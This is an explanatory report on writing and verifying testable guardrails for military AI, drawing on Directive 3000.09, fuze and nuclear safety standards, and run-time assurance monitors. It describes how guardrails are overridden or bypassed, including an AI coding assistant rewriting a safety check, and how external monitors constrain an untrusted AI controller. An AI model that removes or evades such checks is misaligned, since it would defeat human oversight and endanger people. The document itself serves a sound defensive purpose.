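# Technical standards for verifying guardrails on military AI and for preventing their override

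## What guardrails on military AI are and what overriding them means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort surveillance data, suggest targets to a headquarters and, increasingly, steer a weapon through the last part of its flight. A guardrail is a limit on what such a system may do. Engineers can build the limit into the system, for example by preventing a drone from firing outside a marked area. Commanders can also write it into the procedure for using the system, for example by requiring an officer to sign for a strike before a headquarters orders it.

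Governments, soldiers and AI companies disagree about which limits military AI should carry. Whichever limits they choose, someone has to show that those limits exist in the actual weapon and still hold when people find them inconvenient or the software is updated. This became urgent in 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) approved a targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon was also in open dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have a new command for autonomous weapons ready for initial operations by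 October 1, 2027.

### Three kinds of guardrail

Suppose that an armed drone must not hit a hospital. There are three quite different ways to put that rule into effect.

An enforced guardrail is hardware or conventional software outside the AI model. In the hospital case, the drone's fire-control computer checks each aim point the AI model proposes against a list of hospital coordinates and keeps the weapon locked if the point is too close to a listed hospital. The check works even if the model badly misidentifies what is at the aim point, provided that the list is correct and the drone's position fix is accurate.

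A learned guardrail exists only in the AI model's trained behaviour. For example, developers train a model on images of hospitals, ambulances and red-cross markings until it stops proposing them as targets. A language model that refuses to plan an unlawful strike has the same kind of guardrail. The rule is spread across a huge number of numerical settings rather than written in a line of code, so engineers have to test the model on many cases to find out whether it holds. Smoke, an odd camera angle or a reworded request may change the model's response.

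A procedural guardrail depends on people knowing and following a rule, such as an officer who checks every aim point against the hospital list before approving a strike. The Pentagon pointed to this kind when it told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It is hard to observe from outside how well such rules hold up, but there is evidence from a related case, the Pentagon's guidelines for building AI responsibly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.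 The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten approved posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the guidelines.

Verification means using evidence to check that a system meets a stated requirement, and the kind of evidence depends on the guardrail. An engineer can read the code of the coordinate check and run it on aim points on both sides of the boundary. A trained model has no comparable rules to read, so assessors measure how often it succeeds over many trials, which cannot give certainty. To verify the officer's approval, assessors examine logs, training records and exercises that show what officers do when they have half a minute to decide.

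A technical standard is a published document that states requirements and how to check them, so that different assessors reach the same result. "Do not strike hospitals" is too vague for a standard because it gives no distance, map or test, so two honest assessors could watch the same drone and disagree about whether it complied.

### Two meanings of override

In writing on military AI, the word "override" has two nearly opposite uses. One appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. In its glossary, operators override a weapon when they interrupt its operation. The glossary also describes weapons whose operators can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. An override of this sort is itself a guardrail. It needs equipment, usually a control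 and a radio link, and a person who is watching and reacts in time.

In disputes about AI limits, "override" more often means switching off a guardrail so that the weapon can do something it otherwise could not. A loitering munition, for example, is a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target. If the operator sees a school bus and aborts the attack, that is an intervention. If a commander with the proper authority lifts the drone's area limit so that it can chase a convoy, that is an authorised override. If the operator lifts the limit without permission, that is a bypass. The last two may leave the weapon in the same technical state and differ only in whether the person who lifted the limit had the authority to do so.

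An authorized override can still be a mistake. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes a scene from the 1990 film *The Hunt for Red October*. A submarine captain orders the safety features on his own torpedoes switched off to gain an advantage. The torpedoes miss, home in on the nearest large source of noise and destroy his submarine. The captain has the rank to give the order, and the torpedoes behave as designed.

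Designers cannot simply allow operators to intervene and forbid all other changes, because intervention and override rely on the same ability to change a weapon's behaviour from outside. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate "system functions", a broad phrase that covers both an automatic firing mode and the routine that checks whether a drone has left its permitted area. If the same menu and credentials control both, anyone who can halt the weapon can also remove its limits.

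Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a target recogniser starts to mistake ambulances for troop carriers, for example, the repair should not take a year. But engineers could use the same process to make the recogniser ignore ambulance markings, and the faster the process is, the less time testers have to notice such a change.

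Designers can solve part of this problem by letting the emergency control only reduce what a weapon may do, as a stop command does, and putting everything else, including the removal of guardrails, behind separate locks. Updates are harder to classify because a new version may tighten one limit and loosen another, and only testing will reveal which. Stopping a weapon can also be dangerous. If a ship's air-defence gun halts during a missile attack, the crew is exposed, and an enemy who could forge the stop signal could easily cause this. Armed forces therefore have a reason to restrict the stop control too, which makes it slower for legitimate operators to use.

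### Who might defeat a guardrail

The people and programs that could defeat a guardrail have different kinds of access, so a measure that stops one may not stop another.

- The operator has the most frequent occasion. From a control station, a limit that blocks a shot at a vehicle firing on friendly troops looks like a fault, and the operator already holds the controls and the passwords.
- A commander can order a weapon into a use that its testers never examined. Under Directive 3000.09 the combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon so as to escape the senior review without specific approval. That safeguard is itself procedural.
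- The owning state writes the rules, so what it switches off counts as authorised at home (the directive even has a clause for waiving its senior reviews in urgent cases). A rival government facing the same weapon will take little comfort from the permission.
- The supplier writes and updates the software, and could drop a limit from a new version on purpose or by mistake. Officials in Washington worry more about the reverse, a company that shuts down or restricts a system the military depends on.
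- An enemy can break in through a network or the supply chain, but may not need to. If false satellite-navigation signals reach a drone, its computer may correctly calculate that the drone is inside the permitted area when it is miles outside. The guardrail's code is then intact and its protection is gone.
- Other software can do it with nobody intending harm. An update to the navigation program may alter a number on which the area limit depends, or an AI coding assistant may rewrite a safety check while repairing something next to it. Pentagon rules in force since September 8, 2026, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* summarises, treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

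### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or mines.

Its best-known rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though many people read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy prohibits neither their development nor their use, and that human judgment need not mean manual control but can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the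 weapon. A US government paper of 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no fixed level suits every context. This flexibility suits a department that buys everything from torpedoes to drone swarms, but it leaves an assessor with nothing to measure.

A firmer rule requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and within other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. This is close to a testable requirement, because a tester can set the boundary, push the weapon towards it and see whether it complies. The Department of Defense does not prescribe how weapons must meet the rule, so a separate timer and position check could satisfy it, and on paper so could an AI model trained to turn back.

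The directive calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software. Validation checks whether the system suits its purpose, not only whether it meets the written requirement. The weapon must then undergo realistic trials against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, repeat cyber tests throughout development, and confirm that AI components are robust. These steps are meant to reduce failures. For the Pentagon, this means lowering unintended attacks to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so a guardrail that stops too many legitimate attacks would also count as a defect.

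The directive requires anti-tamper measures, which make a component harder to alter or copy, to be appropriate to the harm that could follow from an unintended attack or from interference by "unauthorized parties". It leaves the details to other documents, among them Military Standard 882E on system safety. "Unauthorized parties" describes an enemy hacker much better than an operator with a valid password. For operators, the directive relies on training, certification and readable controls.

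Retesting after changes is the most important requirement for keeping a guardrail effective over time. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change must be verified and tested again to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic trials, can order tests of each new or revised operating state (a condition the system can be in). A change to how the weapon moves between those states may require a new trial of the whole system. The director's power to order tests is discretionary, so its effect depends largely on how often the director uses it.

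Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Several classes of weapon are exempt from the review but must still be tested. They include operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks and target equipment rather than people.

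Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, while The Cipher Brief's contributor regards it as the existing benchmark for military AI. Its weakness for verifying guardrails is that it lists what officials need evidence about but mostly doesn't specify how much evidence they need. The Department of Defense makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing testing metrics and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains no numerical thresholds, so it needs technical standards to supplement it.

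### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline fell on September 3. On July 24, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending.

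It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since then. Vincent's December 2 account of the Autonomous Warfare Command plans does not mention a new edition, but that is weak evidence, because the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. A new edition might not be announced publicly either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest whose requirements outsiders can examine, and what a new one would change is not publicly known.

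Proposals focus on the definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the definition only to the drone or missile that delivers the force. They want it to cover the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike as well. Under the narrow reading, the Pentagon would have to test a guardrail such as the limit on a drone's operating area and protect it against tampering, but the program that sends the drone its targets could be exempt from both requirements.

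## Turning a guardrail into a measurable requirement

The Arms Control Association observed that the Pentagon again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined in 2023, so no weapon can fail a test for it. The Department of Defense's own summary of Directive 3000.09 uses the same adjective for machines, which must have demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability" under realistic conditions. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a similar gap. According to NDTV, it states that reliance on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

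Congress has written safeguards for AI in the intelligence agencies. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) argues that whether they reduce harm or become a box-checking exercise depends partly on whether officials translate general criteria such as "efficacy" and "safety" into concrete specifications. Weapons engineers wrote such specifications for fuzes and warheads decades ago.

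### The parts of a requirement

Imagine a loitering munition with a camera, a warhead, a radio link to an operator and an AI model that proposes targets. It is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary. The army that buys it wants three limits:

- Limit A keeps the munition inside an authorised box on the map and an authorised period of time.
- Limit B requires an operator to approve each target.
- Limit C makes the munition abort when its AI model recognises protected people or objects, such as a wounded soldier or an ambulance.

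Limit B is one way to turn "appropriate human judgment" into an engineering requirement, but the phrase doesn't imply that limit, so the army has to choose it. On the Pentagon's reading, a commander who decides where, when and why to launch may already have exercised enough judgment. The official definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is stricter. Such a weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An operator could still select a column of trucks and let the weapon choose which one to hit. Limit B rules that out by requiring a separate approval for each target.

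The army next has to name the event that must not happen, such as "the munition starts its final dive at an object that the operator has not approved". A range camera and a log of radio messages can establish whether this event occurred, whereas no instrument can record whether "the operator remains in control". The requirement also needs to define a valid approval, because the tracking software might jump from an approved truck to the car beside it, or the truck might drive into a market four minutes after the approval. A valid approval might apply to a single tracked object, expire after 60 seconds, and lapse if the tracker loses the object for more than two seconds.

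The next step is to list the conditions in which the guardrail must work. A munition that passes a test on a clear day with one truck in an empty field may fail in dust, with a jammed radio and six similar trucks. If the list is too short, the test is too easy, and if it is open-ended ("all combat conditions"), testers cannot finish.

The measure specifies what testers count and the unit they count it against, such as failures per dive or per flight hour. If a munition circles for six hours before each dive, a limit of one failure per 10,000 flight hours allows six times as many failures per dive as a limit of one per 10,000 dives. The threshold is the highest failure rate the army will tolerate. Engineers can tell the army what a lower rate would cost, but the choice belongs to whoever is accountable for the consequences.

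The last part of the requirement is a confidence level, because the failure rate observed in a trial is only an estimate. A munition that fails once in 50 dives on average has about a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 test dives without a failure. If the army demands 95 percent confidence, a munition whose true failure rate is worse than the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The number of dives this takes is a separate calculation, and it is often uncomfortably large.

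With illustrative numbers, the requirement for Limit B reads:

> In the listed conditions, no more than 1 in 10,000 of the munition's dives shall be at an object without a valid approval for that object. Testers shall show this with 95 percent confidence, using cameras and radio logs that do not depend on the munition's own records.

An operator who approves everything would satisfy this requirement perfectly, so the army needs a second requirement for the human half. For example, in exercises at the workload expected in combat, where one proposed target in ten is a planted mistake, operators might have to reject at least 95 percent of the planted mistakes, again with 95 percent confidence. This is still a proxy for judgment, because it measures only whether operators catch the kinds of mistake that the designers of the exercise thought of.

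### Weapon standards that used numbers

Nuclear weapons engineers learned early that a safety limit depends on how the risk is measured. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia National Laboratories engineer Weaver, describes a Pentagon study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened and calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion, while others also factored in how likely an accident was. It was unclear whether a stated probability covered one weapon or all of them, and one year or a weapon's lifetime, so officials could not settle whether a given design was safe enough.

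On January 21, 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland and scattered radioactive material. Less than two months later, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission a letter with two numerical limits. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the letter. Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which in the letter is the acceleration of launch. One covers normal conditions, in which the weapon should remain fully reliable, and the other covers abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, in which nobody expects it to. The abnormal limit applies to each accident, so a designer cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

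A fuze, the device that sets off a munition's explosive, raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It must stay safe in a truck and in a gun barrel, then work a few seconds later. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* divides the fuze's life into phases and sets a maximum failure rate for each. Arming means that the fuze becomes able to fire, and functioning means that it fires.

Diplomats have also set numerical limits for weapons. Remotely delivered mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter, can remain dangerous long after a battle. The Technical Annex to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, therefore limits how many anti-personnel mines of this kind may remain dangerous.

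| Standard | Forbidden event | Conditions | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear criteria of 1968 | Premature nuclear detonation | Normal, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear criteria of 1968 | Premature nuclear detonation | Abnormal, before the pre-arm signal | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident or exposure |
| MIL-STD-1316E | Fuze arms or functions | Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 fuzes |
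| MIL-STD-1316E | Fuze arms | Before the munition leaves its launch tube | 1 in 10,000 fuzes |
| MIL-STD-1316E | Fuze functions | Before the munition leaves its launch tube | 1 in 1,000,000 fuzes |
| MIL-STD-1316E | Fuze arms | After arming starts or the munition leaves the tube, before it is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 fuzes |
| Amended Protocol II | Mine has not destroyed itself | 30 days after delivery | 10 percent of activated mines |
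| Amended Protocol II | Mine still works as a mine | 120 days after delivery | 1 in 1,000 activated mines |

The limits for mines show how designers can reach a low failure rate by combining two less reliable mechanisms. If 10 percent of mines fail to destroy themselves, a back-up that disables all but 1 percent of those mines leaves one in a thousand active. The required back-up is self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out irreversibly.

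Nuclear weapons engineers also multiplied the failure rates of separate subsystems. According to Wolfgang, a subsystem that fails no more than once in a million accidents is almost impossible to verify, because testers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons programme would ever produce. Testers can verify two subsystems that each fail no more than once in a thousand accidents, and in series these have a combined failure rate of no more than one in a million. Weaver warns that this works only if the subsystems fail for unrelated reasons. If one fire disables both, the combined rate is closer to one in a thousand.

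Even with Walske's clearer wording, Sandia's safety department could not calculate the probabilities from experience, because too few weapons had been in accidents. Its engineers burned circuit boards and switches and found that parts meant to block electricity behaved unpredictably in fires. They turned to design rules whose effects they could understand physically, such as requiring that a component essential to detonation fail permanently in a fire before the barriers around it give way. The one-in-a-million figure thus became a target that engineers support with tests of parts, computer models and an argument about independence. Nobody measures it directly on whole weapons.

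Fuze designers work in the same way. The Department of Defense requires them to verify failure rates "to the extent practical by test and analysis" and adds structural rules. The text reproduced by Integrated Publishing requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each released by a different feature of the environment, so that a single knock in a warehouse cannot release both. It must also be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand. The equivalent text for rocket motor ignition systems, which Integrated Publishing also reproduces, sets the same limit of one in a million before arming begins.

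The fuze rates in the table come from revision E. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), an Army briefing on a draft of the Department of Defense's later *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), describes two additions that matter for AI. The draft added a confidence level to the "no-fire threshold" of an initiator, the part that starts the explosion. It defined the threshold as the energy at which the initiator fires with a probability of one in a thousand, at 95 percent confidence. The draft also required safety features to be functionally isolated from the munition's other processes, and any component that designers could not isolate had to meet the fuze standard too.

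The protocol's Technical Annex specifies a forbidden event, a period and a rate, but no test method, soil or temperature range, or confidence level, so two governments could test the same mine differently and honestly report different results. States could also defer compliance for older mines by up to nine years. For remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no rate. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can omit these mechanisms if it fences, marks and guards the area and clears the mines before leaving, which replaces a built-in guardrail with a procedural one. A good result on the test range also does not guarantee the same rate in the field, and munitions that met a numerical standard have later failed in war.

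Numerical limits also meet resistance from users. A nuclear weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and never otherwise, which Weaver calls the "Always/Never" problem. Each added safety switch is another part that can fail and leave the owner with a dud. In the late 1950s the Army objected on these grounds when Sandia proposed another switch for missile warheads. If an army's requirement covers only the "never" half, its own operators have a reason to defeat the guardrail.

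### What the current standards measure

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to Military Standard 882E (2012), the Pentagon's general method for system safety. Engineers list hazards and rate each one's severity from negligible to catastrophic and its likelihood from improbable to frequent. The standard's suggested figure for "improbable" is less than one in a million over an item's life. Severity and likelihood together determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk. The ratings therefore don't set a maximum risk, because a sufficiently senior official can accept a high one.

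The standard uses a different scale for software because a new program has no failure history from which to calculate a probability. Engineers rate how much control the software has over the hazard, and that rating determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. An AI model that chooses targets for a munition would rank near the top of the scale and receive the most thorough testing, but 882E sets no maximum failure rate for the model.

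Civilian industry makes more use of numerical requirements. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and it defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates only occasionally, the lowest level allows between one failure in ten demands and one in a hundred, and the highest between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Limit A fits this scheme well if each arrival at the edge of the box counts as one demand. But the rates describe random hardware failures. To control mistakes in software, the standard prescribes development techniques, and its 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at every level except the lowest.

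The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have tried to bridge this gap. Their 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI components by whether engineers can assess them with existing safety methods, need additional methods, or have no adequate methods. It also distinguishes components that perform the safety function from those kept separate enough not to interfere with it. A technical report gives guidance, not requirements, so a product cannot pass or fail it. The two bodies began work on another document, TS 22440, to supply requirements.

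ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is closer to Limit B. It covers controllability, meaning whether people can observe an AI system's state, move it into another state and take control of it, and how much time and effort the handover takes. An army could use this vocabulary to specify how the munition hands a decision to its operator, but it would still have to set its own threshold, such as "the munition breaks off its dive within half a second of the stop command".

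ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies to organisations. Auditors check whether a company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes, much as they do for quality management. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, describes the standard as voluntary and notes that the US military adopts ISO standards where appropriate. A certified company could still sell a munition that attacks ambulances, because the audit covers how the company works and does not test the weapon.

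British and NATO rules are also mostly about process. The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It requires teams to assess ethical and safety risks, appoint responsible officers and plan testing across a system's life, but it leaves the acceptable failure rate to each project. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their AI projects respect international law and the alliance's values. NATO's principles for responsible use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. An assessor can use them to decide which questions to raise, but cannot judge the hypothetical munition's "reliability" until someone specifies an event, conditions and a rate.

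Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer are to write testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles. The directive contains neither set. Engineers can draw on sixty years of experience with fuzes and warheads for the non-AI requirements, but the AI requirements have to be developed from words such as "responsible" and "equitable".

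### Checking by documents

The Pentagon's new contract templates for AI include a vague requirement and no test for it. The templates carry out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", for which *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), set the government-wide rules. Large language models, which write text, must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Government Executive (2025) quotes the first principle, that such models "shall prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The wording doesn't include an error rate, a set of questions or a scoring method.

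Under the templates, officials verify compliance through paperwork. According to MeriTalk, a supplier may have to provide an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, resources for users and a way for them to report suspect outputs. For riskier uses, officials may also request information about training, evaluations and safeguards. When an official sends written notice of an apparent violation, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Compliance is a material condition of the contract, so the department has grounds to act against a supplier that refuses to correct a problem. Pentagon offices may adapt the language to the complexity and risk of what they are buying.

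This method is cheap, gives officials legal leverage, and can produce documents revealing that a supplier never tested for a problem. It also suits qualities that nobody has yet measured. But two officials can read the same output and disagree about whether it violates anything. In comments with three other organisations on similar contract terms for civilian agencies, the privacy group EPIC (2026) called the principles ill-defined and urged the government to remove them.

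The templates concern a chatbot's answers and may not apply to the software in a weapon. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that OMB's guidance excludes models used on national security systems. But an army could easily write Limit C into a contract in the same way, by requiring a policy statement, a description of the model and a complaints procedure. It would then learn of a violation after a strike, and the supplier would have three weeks to reply.

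### Writing Limits A and C

Limit A is the easiest of the three to write, because its forbidden event is a matter of geometry and time:

> In the listed conditions, including jammed and falsified satellite navigation, no more than 1 in 10,000 flights shall end with the warhead detonating more than 20 metres outside the authorised box or after the authorised period. Testers shall show this with 95 percent confidence, using range radar and a clock independent of the munition.

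The independent radar is needed because a drone deceived by false navigation signals would record in its own log that it had stayed inside the box. The 20 metres allow for ordinary navigation error. Even if each munition exactly meets the threshold, an army that launches 5,000 of them has about a 39 percent chance of at least one detonation outside the rules. A government that finds this risk unacceptable has to tighten the threshold or launch fewer munitions. Since the limit depends on two quantities, position and time, engineers can build a separate check on each and combine them as the fuze designers did.

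Limit C looks similar but is much harder. As the army first phrased it, the munition aborts when its model recognises protected people or objects. A model that recognised nothing would comply every time. The requirement has to refer to what is actually in front of the munition, whatever the model makes of it:

> When the munition encounters people or objects on the protected list, in the listed conditions, it shall abort in at least 99 percent of encounters. When it encounters a lawful target, it shall wrongly abort in no more than 10 percent of encounters. Testers shall show with 95 percent confidence that the munition meets both limits, separately for each class and condition, on scenes the developer has never seen.

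Each clause closes a loophole. Without the second sentence, a munition that always aborts would pass. Without separate results for each class, a good average could hide a serious failure. Suppose a test contains 900 ambulances and 100 wounded soldiers, and the model recognises every ambulance but misses eight of the soldiers. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 percent, which looks like a pass, but it has missed 8 percent of the wounded soldiers.

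The requirement is still weak, and better drafting cannot fix it, because testers need to know the right answer in every scene. Radar can show whether a drone left its permitted area, but there is no instrument for determining whether a man in civilian clothes is a fighter. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems, describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. He proposes testing against thousands of such ambiguous scenes. That would expose many errors, but people have to label the scenes first, and where they disagree, the test measures agreement with whichever answer they settled on.

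Amended Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps. If soldiers are unsure whether a house, school or place of worship is serving a military purpose, it requires them to presume that it is not. Engineers could apply the same rule by making a munition abort whenever its model estimates at least a 5 percent chance that an object is protected, instead of waiting for 50 percent. The munition would overlook fewer protected objects but wrongly abort more often, which was the Army's earlier complaint about safety switches. The estimate also comes from the model itself, which can be confidently wrong about a scene unlike any in its training data.

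Listing the conditions is also difficult for some limits. For Limit A, testers can list the main ways to upset a position fix and reproduce them on a range. For Limit C, they would have to list everything that can change how a person or vehicle looks from the air, including an enemy painting a troop carrier as an ambulance, which endangers the crews of real ambulances. The number of wrongful attacks also depends on how many of the objects are protected, so a correctly measured error rate does not determine it. If 5 percent of the objects that the munition approaches are protected and it fails to recognize one in a hundred of them, it will attack a protected object about once in 2,000 approaches. Over a road full of refugees, where half of the objects are protected, the same model will do so once in 200.

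Multiplying failure rates made the nuclear and fuze standards workable, but it helps little here because the failures are unlikely to be independent. A second camera that feeds the same model repeats the first camera's mistake, and two different models trained on similar pictures may well share a blind spot. An AI model that cannot recognise a particular kind of ambulance also has that defect in every munition that carries it, whereas a cracked switch affects only one fuze.

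Recognition tests cannot cover some legal duties, such as proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Callahan accepts that no simple accuracy score can capture this judgment. He suggests giving planning systems simulated problems and checking whether they offer a smaller munition or another angle of attack when a school is nearby. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a comparable test on foreign-policy decisions and found that prominent language models recommended escalation more often for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. Such tests can reveal a tendency, but people must still decide how much of it is acceptable.

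The same decision applies to the one-in-a-hundred figure in Limit C. The law of war prohibits attacks directed at civilians and sets no tolerated error rate, so a government that specifies one may seem to permit errors up to that rate. If it specifies none, the rate is whatever the model achieves, and nobody has agreed to it. Designers can limit the effect of this choice by moving protected objects out of Limit C where possible. A hospital with known coordinates can be excluded from the authorised box, which Limit A enforces without the munition having to recognise the hospital. Wounded soldiers and moving ambulances have no fixed coordinates, so the munition still depends on its model to recognise them.

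## Enforcing limits outside the AI model

The munition can respect Limit A even when its AI model makes a mistake, provided that something other than the model enforces the limit. Engineers usually do this with run-time assurance, in which a simple, thoroughly checked program monitors a complex controller while it runs and takes over before the controller breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the enforcing program works the same way whatever controller it supervises, so engineers can verify it without first verifying the AI.

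### Monitor, backup and switch

The AI model that steers the munition is treated as an untrusted controller. It proposes each movement, and a monitor predicts where that movement would lead. A switch connects either the AI model or a backup controller to the motors. The backup can do only a few simple things, such as brake and hover. The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified one that takes over when a safety condition is at risk of being violated. Other designs change the AI model's command only as much as safety requires, so a munition might move along the edge of its permitted area where a Simplex design would make it stop.

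ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, turned this arrangement into requirements for unmanned aircraft in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. It adds an input manager, which screens sensor data before the other components use them. The components act in this order:

1. The input manager discards invalid readings and checks that the rest are consistent with each other and with the way the aircraft can physically move.
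2. The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies some way inside the actual limit.
3. If the behaviour is within the threshold, the switch passes the AI model's command through unchanged.
4. If it is beyond the threshold, the monitor selects a backup and the switch sends the backup's command instead.
5. When the AI model's behaviour becomes acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it.

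If the aircraft crosses the actual limit, ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole arrangement, even if the backup was already in control. Designers therefore have to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They also have to calculate the arrangement's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can correct it. If the munition's monitor works in any wind but its motors cannot hold position in winds above 20 m/s, coverage ends at 20 m/s, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the munition in stronger winds. This could mean a rule against launching in a gale, so an enforced guardrail may still depend on a procedural one.

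ASTM F3269 sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves the rigour required of each component to a separate safety assessment, where an army would set Limit A's figure of 1 in 10,000. The standard only recommends keeping the components in separate partitions, although a monitor that shares a processor with the AI model could freeze when the model crashes. It is stricter about overrides. The switch may accept instructions only from the monitor, so an operator who wants to overrule the monitor cannot command the switch directly.

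Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not need to reverify the monitor that enforces the limits when they change the AI controller. Checking frequent software updates would therefore take much less work, although the Pentagon's directive would still require tests of the updated weapon. The earlier verification no longer applies if an update breaks the monitor's assumptions, for example by letting the munition fly faster than the monitor's designers expected.

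### The record of Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has had run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM F3269 includes a worked example of this type of system, in which the pilot is the untrusted controller.

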